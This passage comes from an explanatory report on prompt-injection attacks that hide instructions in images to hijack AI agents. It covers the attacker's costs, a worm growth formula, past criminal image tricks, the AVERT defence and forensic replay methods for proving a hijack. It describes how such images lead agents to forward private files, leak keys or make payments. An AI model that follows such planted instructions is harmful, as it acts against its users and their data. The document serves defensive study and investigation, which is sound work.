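Aichberger and colleagues concede that an agent has to encounter their image and run a model they made it for. But they argue that if agents became as popular as chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of systems.

The arithmetic is correct, since one in a million of 300 million users is 300. The number of chatbot users is also well supported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), ChatGPT alone had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026.

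We can only assume that agents will become equally popular, and so far they have far fewer users. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the product, reported that OpenAI's browser-using ChatGPT Agent peaked at four million weekly paying users and fell below one million within months. Coding agents have done better. OpenAI's Codex had roughly 8 million weekly users by mid-July 2026, according to company executives' figures reported by The Next Web (2026), but coding agents do much of their work with text. If an attack succeeded against one user in a million, 8 million users would mean 8 compromised systems.

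The success rate is also an assumption, because no experiment produced it. Across all users the rate could be zero, for instance if none of the agents that encountered the image ran a model it worked on, so the phrase "as low as one in a million" wrongly suggests a cautious minimum.

Still, the figure isn't far-fetched. With the first example's inputs, the image would hijack about one in every 2,500 agents that viewed the page, so compromising 300 systems would take about 740,000 agent views. If agents made up 0.2% of visitors, the page would need about 370 million total views, which a large advertising campaign could reach but most wallpapers could not. The argument is a good reason to fix the weakness before agents become common, but it doesn't show that hundreds of systems are at risk now.

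Aichberger and colleagues also raise the possibility of a worm, an image that makes each hijacked agent share it with others. The paper calls this a first demonstration, but neither of the two programs tested shared a post. A worm keeps growing only if each hijack leads to more than one new hijack:

$$n\times a\times m\times d\times e>1$$

where $n$ is the number of views that each shared post receives. With the first example's inputs, every post would need about 246,000 views, so the worm would die out almost at once. On a site that only agents visited, with 80% of them on a susceptible model, 62 views per post would be enough. This is probably the best argument for worrying about places where many similar agents read one another's posts.

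### What each method costs an attacker

In its report on prompt injections in web pages, Google noted that attackers "tend to engage based on cost/benefit considerations". Google thought injection had been unattractive because it was difficult and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably.

If an attacker bought advertising at an assumed price of $2 per thousand views, a million views would cost $2,000. Each of the 4 hijacks in the first example would then cost about $500, or about $2,500 with Packer's share of agent traffic. With 80% of agents susceptible, the cost would fall to about $12. Even at $12, the scammer who wanted agents to buy a $3 licence would lose money, but someone stealing a company's access keys might profit in all three cases.

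The attacker also has to make the attack, and here the methods differ a lot.

| Cost | Hidden text in a page's code | Faint words in an image | Computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Basic web editing | Basic picture editing | Machine-learning engineering and knowledge of the agent's software |
| Computing | Almost none | Almost none, unless the attacker searches for better wording | Thousands of optimisation steps on rented processors |
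| Testing | A few trials on the product | Trials on the product, including any resizing | A working copy of the agent and many screen layouts |
| Reuse | Often works on several models | Sometimes works on several models | Mostly limited to the models used to make it |
| Risk of detection | Highest, since a text search can find it | Lower, though text recognition may find it | Lowest for the image itself |

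Computing is the smallest obstacle to using a perturbation. The longest optimisation by Aichberger and colleagues, for a patch that worked on three models, took about 74,000 steps. Evaluating all nine patches took roughly 300 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, or 2,400 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $4,800, and a criminal could spend less by testing far less thoroughly.

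Labour probably costs more. According to a comment quoted on the conference poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), the main expense is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without an obvious signature. Making a perturbation for an agent takes even more work, because the attacker must reproduce the agent's resizing and output format, and do so again when either changes.

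The paper's title refers to the calculation that shows which way to nudge each pixel. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the strategy that takes fewer resources. They looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also studied a commercial phishing detector, which was unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Of the pages they examined from this group, most looked unlike the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks known for decades.

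That sample could easily have missed computed attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-made adversarial example would be misclassified with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove the claim in their title, and they call for better forensic methods. Their evidence also predates today's agents. Hijacking an agent can give an attacker the use of someone's accounts, which would justify more effort than fooling a phishing detector, which only gets a page past one safeguard.

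The number of queries, the usual measure of an attack's cost, can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal might well prefer the faster approach, since extra queries can cost less than extra days of work. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

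*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that research often assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice. That criticism applies to perturbation studies mainly when the target agent runs on a closed model.

### How offenders have used altered images before

Criminals have used altered images against AI systems for years. The best-documented case is in *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a study of pornographic advertisements on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. The advertisers had added noise, texture or blur to the images, or removed the colour so that detectors couldn't look for skin tones. The researchers found over 4,000 of these advertisements among about 4.04 million images, or roughly one in a thousand. One campaign used 1,325 of them to promote illicit apps.

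Of the advertisements the researchers found, 35.6% got past all four commercial or open detectors they tried. The researchers counted an image only if it evaded at least one detector, so this isn't the success rate of everything the advertisers made. But the evidence of real use is strong, because the images were live on platforms that ban such material and carried contact details for customers, and the advertisers had spread them partly through 1,676 hijacked accounts.

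The advertisers only had to fool the software, and crude editing was enough. Yuan and colleagues wrote that people could clearly see the distortions, but the advertisers had no reason to hide them from customers who wanted the pictures.

Fraud against face recognition has caused larger losses. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that Shanghai authorities prosecuted two people. They had bought photographs and personal data on the black market, animated the faces to nod and blink, and hijacked phone cameras so that the system received their video instead of a live picture. They used the identities they obtained to issue fake tax invoices through a shell company.

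Reports differ on how much the pair made. Biometric Update wrote that they netted 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, while South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives $76.2 million as the value of the invoices. A forger can earn far less than an invoice's face value. MITRE (2023) cites losses of over $77 million and calls the case an "adversarial attack". The criminals showed the system a convincing fake of the right face, and the published descriptions mention no computed perturbation, so the term fits only in a broad sense.

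A similar case in Brazil involved more accounts. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025), an opinion article, describes a police operation against a gang that used deepfakes, simulated videos and realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts on the government's Gov.br service. The article is a secondary source, so it is weaker evidence than a court record.

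The means to commit face-recognition fraud also went on sale, so a buyer would not have needed to understand the model. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023) lists black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $300 for software and lessons in animating them, and $250 for a modified device.

Researchers' own demonstrations can inflate the count of real-world attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. One of its categories is for attacks that academics carried out without malice, even against systems in use.

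In the documented crimes, offenders altered images when getting the money depended on a picture, and they used the simplest alteration that worked. An attacker who wants to hijack an agent can usually try text first. If a criminal does use an image, it will most likely be a picture with words in it.

### What could change the choice

Better text filters would make images more attractive to attackers, and Aichberger and colleagues point out that filters are getting better at blocking malicious text. An attacker whose text is blocked could put the same words in a picture, which is much easier than computing a perturbation. Perturbations would become the better option mainly if vendors also learned to catch words in images reliably. At that point, some attackers would probably give up on the agent and send its owner an ordinary phishing email.

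A popular open-weight model would more directly increase the number of agents one image could reach. Once an attacker has made an image for that model, each additional agent that runs it is another possible victim, with no extra work for the attacker. A leak of a leading company's weights could have the same effect, since a few companies produce most agent traffic.

Automation could reduce the engineering work. Google expects AI agents to make injection cheaper for attackers, and criminals are already developing injection tools. If a coding agent could rebuild a target's resizing and parsing software and run the optimisation, the attacker would need much less skill. But automation would also make text attacks easier, so perturbations would become more attractive relative to text only if automation saved more work on them.

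Defences for images could push attackers the other way. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, a study from November 2026, describe a defence that looks for a perturbation's effects inside the model. The model first answers as usual. The software then compares the internal values that the image produced with those that clean images normally produce, and finds the directions $u$ in which they differ most by solving

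$$C\,u=\lambda\,B\,u$$

where $C$ summarises the values for this image and $B$ those for clean images. A large $\lambda$ means that the image is unusually strong in a direction that clean images rarely use. The software combines the most unusual directions with the overall shift away from clean images, and tests how the answer depends on them. If the answer becomes much less likely once the software removes them, the image probably forced it. An answer is also suspicious if it stays likely when the software replaces the user's question with an unrelated one, such as "What is 17 plus 25?" In either case, the model answers again without the unusual directions.

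On four open models, AVERT cut the average attack success rate from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, while the models kept at least 96% of their performance on ordinary tasks. A rival method that rebuilds each image stopped every attack, but the models kept only 67.5% to 89.3% of their performance, partly because the method erased fine text, which agents need when reading a screen. The most relevant test for agents used attacks meant to force the models to make tool calls. These attacks succeeded 61.0% to 88.3% of the time without AVERT and at most 0.4% of the time with it.

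Nguyen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. On one model, Qwen2-VL, images designed to survive the removal succeeded 22.9% to 25.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% to 84.4% without the defence. When the attacker also tried to pass both tests, success fell to 14.6% or less, mostly because the changes needed to pass them weakened the attack.

If AVERT reduced AgentHijack's success rate in the same proportion, the 162 hijacks in the second example would fall to about 1, or to about 50 against an attacker who had planned for AVERT. These are rough guesses, because the study tested models answering questions about pictures, not agents working through a task. It also tested only perturbations, not faint lettering, which takes an attacker less effort. AVERT needs access to the model's internal values, so people who run open-weight models on their own machines would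 have to install it themselves.

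## What would prove that a hidden image had hijacked an agent?

An investigator would have to show that the image reached the model, that the model acted differently because of it, and that the action did some damage. Finding a strange image in the agent's browsing history wouldn't be enough, since an agent may process thousands of images before anything goes wrong.

### The evidence for one incident

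| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original image file | What the attacker made | Whether any agent received it |
| Delivery record, such as an advertising log or a chat message | Where the image was, and when | Whether the model processed it |
| Exact screenshot or picture the model received, after resizing | Which pixels were in the model's input | Whether they affected its output |
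| Model's output and action log | What the model wrote and what the software did | Why the model wrote it |
| Damage, such as a missing payment or leaked file | That somebody lost something | Whether the agent caused the loss |
| Accounts and servers of whoever placed the image | Who stood to gain | Whether the attack worked |

In a real case, investigators would probably lack the evidence connecting these rows. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of how to audit agents that use computers, points out that a server log doesn't prove that a model received a page, and that receiving a page doesn't prove that the model relied on it. In their AgentHijack experiments, Liu and colleagues could follow a patch from the web page to a copied file because they ran both the attack and the agent, and kept the screenshots, model outputs, parsed actions, logs and final checks of the computer.

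In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what the agent OpenClaw leaves on its owner's disk. Its transcripts include every tool call with its arguments and result. OpenClaw saves pictures that users send by chat to a folder and records their location in the transcript. However, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours and doesn't keep the full input that the model received at each step. A victim who noticed a loss a week later could establish what the agent did, and might find the picture, but could only approximate what the model had processed.

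The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused its actions. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of Claude and Gemini release only summaries of a model's reasoning, and other researchers have shown that models often leave out the cues that shaped an answer. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes a simpler problem with record-keeping. An agent may cite "in-3" as the source of an account number, which is useless unless the records show which document had that label. Developers could avoid this by storing every image with its label and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

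It also matters whether the person who placed the image was a researcher. A live payment account, a server that collects stolen data and repeated use against unrelated people suggest a criminal. A harmless test command and a prompt report to the vendor suggest a researcher. None of these signs is conclusive, because criminals run harmless tests too. The best evidence would be somebody using what the agent gave away, for instance by logging in with a leaked key.

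### Replaying the session

Even a complete set of records shows only that the bad action came after the image. To find out whether the image caused it, investigators can replay the session:

1. They restore the agent to its state just before it received the image, with the same request, instructions, memory and tools.
2. They replace the real email, payment and file tools with imitations, so that the replay can't repeat the damage.
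3. They run the session many times with the suspect image, many times with a clean copy and many times with no image.
4. They count the bad actions in each version, using a definition they chose before the first run.

Suppose the agent forwards a private file in 18 of 20 runs with the image and in 1 of 20 without it. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 70–97% and 1–24%, so they are far apart. If the image made no difference, the chance of a split at least this lopsided, given 19 bad actions in 40 runs, would be

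$$\frac{\binom{20}{18}\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{19}\binom{20}{0}}{\binom{40}{19}}\approx 3\times10^{-8}$$

or about 3 in 100 million. Let $p_1$ be the rate of bad actions with the image and $p_0$ the rate without it. If the image never prevents a bad action, the share of the bad actions in the first group that happened because of the image is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=\frac{0.90-0.05}{0.90}\approx 94\%$$

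If we take the least favourable ends of both intervals, this falls to about 66%, so more runs would be worth doing if a court case depended on the answer.

The clean copy helps separate the effect of the hidden signal from that of the visible picture. If the agent also forwarded the file in 17 of 20 runs with the clean copy, the cause would more likely be something visible in the picture. If investigators don't have the unaltered original, they would have to make a substitute, for example by blurring the suspect image, but blurring changes more than the hidden signal.

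Moving the image slightly may help to identify the attack method. When Liu and colleagues moved a patch to eight new positions, it stopped working at all of them, whereas faint words would probably still work after a small shift. A perturbation computed for many positions might also still work, so the result is only a clue.

The replay also has to start at the right step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads an injected message, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. In the log, the refund call looks like the cause, but the agent had already made the decision one step earlier. Shah's software reruns the session from each step and looks for the last point at which a new decision still changes the outcome. Asking a language model to read the log and name the step is much less reliable. On a benchmark Shah cites, the best such method was right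 about 14% of the time. Shah has validated the replay method only on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy in a real investigation is unknown.

### What can spoil the test

The same agent can behave differently in identical conditions. When Gruber and Hilgert repeatedly asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. Some of this variation comes from random sampling of the model's words, but Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because the provider's hardware processes requests in batches of different sizes. A single replay therefore proves very little, whether or not the agent repeats the behavior.

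Twenty runs are enough to test an image that works 90% of the time. If the image works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will produce no bad action. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate, a tester would need about 435 runs of each version.

A low rate of bad actions in test runs doesn't rule out the image as the cause. An attacker can show an image that rarely works to thousands of agents, and only the owners of the hijacked ones will call an investigator. Ten bad actions in 1,000 runs with the image and none in 1,000 without it would still be good evidence that the image has an effect. If it had none, all ten would occur in the runs with the image only about once in 1,000 times.

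A model update is harder to deal with. If the image still works on the new model, that is helpful evidence, but if it fails, the investigator learns little about the old one. Testing the old model would require the vendor to have kept it, along with the code that resized the pictures. Open-weight models make this much easier. Shah found that a run can be replayed exactly if the model runs alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed.

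Investigators can also ruin the image without noticing. If they download it from a social network or paste it into a support ticket, software may recompress it and destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. To detect this, they can compare the file's hash with the one in the agent's log. If the website recompressed the image before the agent visited, the compressed version is the one to test.

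If the screenshot is missing, investigators can rebuild the page and capture it again at the same window size. But the page or its advertisements may have changed, so the new screenshot may not match what the agent saw. A successful replay would therefore show that the image could have hijacked the agent, but not prove that it did.

### Could something else explain it?

Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, and runs without the image measure how often. The details of the action are evidence too. An agent might delete the wrong folder by accident, but it is very unlikely to produce the attacker's email address by chance.

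Another check is to replace the user's request with a neutral one and keep everything else the same. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses this check as a defence, replaying a step with the real request and with a neutral one, and with the outside content both as it arrived and after cleaning. If the agent still tries to forward the file when nobody has asked it to do anything with files, the content is probably causing the action. This check would be much less useful for an altered product picture, because without a request to shop the agent might buy nothing, even if the picture had changed which product it chose in the original run.

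An ordinary scam can mislead an agent without any hidden instruction. The security company Guardio sent Perplexity's Comet browser a fake bank email, and the agent clicked the link and prompted the user to enter credentials on a phishing page.

Text on the same page is probably the most likely rival explanation, since text attacks are much more common than image attacks. To test for it, the investigator needs four versions of the session: with both the image and the suspicious text, with each alone, and with neither. The search for text has to include the page's code, earlier messages and the agent's memory files, since an old injection could remain in any of them.

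The four versions may show that neither the image nor the text is enough alone. In Ghostcommit, the attack on coding agents, a text file directed the agent to the image that held the instructions. Removing either one would presumably have stopped the attack, so removing them one at a time would make each look fully responsible. Shah handles a similar problem with two steps by averaging each step's contribution over the different combinations. In an artificial case where both steps had to go wrong, this gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. A report of an incident that needed both the image and the text should call it a combined attack.

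If money left an account but the agent's log contains no payment, and the login came from an unfamiliar device, the thief probably used a stolen password instead of hijacking the agent to make the payment. But the log could be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing OpenClaw's transcripts with its runtime logs, because a tool call that appears only in the logs may mean that someone edited the transcript. A hijacked agent could also have leaked the password before the theft, in which case the investigator has to find the leak and replay that session.

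### Measuring the threat across many systems

Finding out how common the attack is would take image scans, decoy agents, vendor records and regular product tests. As of late 2026, some of these exist for text injection, but none has produced a public report of a confirmed hijacking by a hidden image.

No one appears to have published a scan of live image collections for attacks on agents. WAInjectBench, the detector benchmark by Liu and colleagues, could be used to test a scanner, but its malicious images came from research attacks and don't show what is in circulation. The earlier study of altered pornographic advertisements covered about four million images, which suggests that the scale is manageable. False alarms are the bigger obstacle. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of harmless pictures would flag about 400,000 in a collection of ten million. Researchers could narrow these down by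 giving each flagged picture to several popular models with a neutral question and keeping the pictures that make a model produce a command. This would miss a perturbation made for a model they didn't try.

Researchers could run decoy agents that browse ordinary websites with fake passwords and payment cards, and watch for anyone using those passwords or cards. No public project seems to do this for hidden images. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) surveys the reverse arrangement, in which fake computers attract attacking AI agents.

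*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a set of fake tools that a decoy agent could include and that no legitimate task requires. The paper treats any call to one of them as a confirmed injection. That claim is too strong, because a confused model can call the wrong tool, and the call doesn't show whether text or an image prompted it. Replaying the run could settle both questions.

A decoy would also need to visit many pages. Khodayari and colleagues found text injections on about eight pages in a million. If hidden images were equally common, an agent visiting pages at random would need about 375,000 visits for a 95% chance of meeting one. At AgentHijack's average success rate of 20.3%, it would need about 1.8 million visits for the same chance of being hijacked. Choosing riskier sites would reduce the number of visits needed. However, attackers might learn to recognise decoys. *Say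 Shibboleth* cites an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source decoy computers in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues, and in 19% when it didn't.

BrowseSafe++, by Chen and colleagues, is the closest thing to shared vendor data. Its 32,187 text injections come from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. To protect privacy, the researchers rewrote the pages around the injections and made new screenshots, so outsiders can't check the original pixels for anything the text search missed.

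We also can't tell from the data whether attacks are becoming more common. The number of distinct injections fell from 13,500 in the last quarter of 2025 to 4,281 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 7,437 in the second, but the researchers sampled some of the pages and didn't report how many the agent had read in total. A useful data release on images would say how many were processed, how many were checked and how many changed an agent's behaviour in a replay.

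In August 2026, a group of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for a wider scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records. The draft also covers near misses, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Near-miss reports could matter a great deal for hidden images, because when an agent refuses a planted instruction there is no victim to complain, but the image is still evidence of an attempt.

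MITRE runs an exchange to which anyone can submit an AI incident, but it shares the anonymised data only with trusted contributors, so a hidden-image case could be there without the public knowing. A US government centre for sharing information on AI threats was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive details such as the agent's reasoning, so a researcher may be unable to tell a hijack from a mistake.

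The BrowseSafe++ team's test of adaptive text attacks is a reasonable model for testing image attacks. The researchers put seven agents in a sandbox with invented private data and defined success in advance. They allowed up to 64 attempts per task, starting with the original injection and revising it after each failure based on the agent's response. This raised the success rate from at most 4.00% of tasks to between 30.66% on Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% on Kimi K2. For goals that required changing something in an application, the rate on Claude Sonnet 5 was only 7.90%, which is a good reason to report actions separately from corrupted answers.

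Repeating this with hidden images would mean testing the actual products, with their own resizing and permission settings. The testers shouldn't sell the product or a defence. They should fix some images before the first trial, as Zhao and colleagues did, to measure how often an unprepared attacker succeeds as well as one who can adapt. None of the image studies described so far tests a current product with a hidden signal and reports an end-to-end success rate over many trials.

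### Questions to ask of a new claim

The table shows how six questions apply to a paper, a product demonstration and a field report. The answer to the first question is often enough to tell whether a headline about an "attack" describes a crime or an experiment.

| Question | AgentHijack | Calendar theft through Gemini CLI | Scam page with text drawn on a canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who placed the image, and whose system did it affect? | Researchers; their own virtual machines | Researchers; their own demonstration | A scammer; no known victim |
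| Did pixels carry a signal that people would miss? | Pixels carried it, but a change of this size may be visible | Yes, the words appeared only after shrinking | Pixels carried words, and the page repeated them in other forms |
| Which model or product was the target? | Small open models in publicly available agents | Google's product, with Zapier calls approved automatically | An unidentified AI ad checker |
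| What counted as success, and how often did it happen? | The intended change to the computer, in 20.3% of cases | Data reached the attacker's address; no rate published | Nobody observed a success |
| What else could explain the result? | Little, since harmless and misplaced patches failed | Little, since an agent would hardly choose that address by chance | Any of the page's 24 injection attempts, if a checker did approve the advertisement |
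| What does it establish? | A laboratory demonstration | A demonstration on a product | An attempt in the wild |
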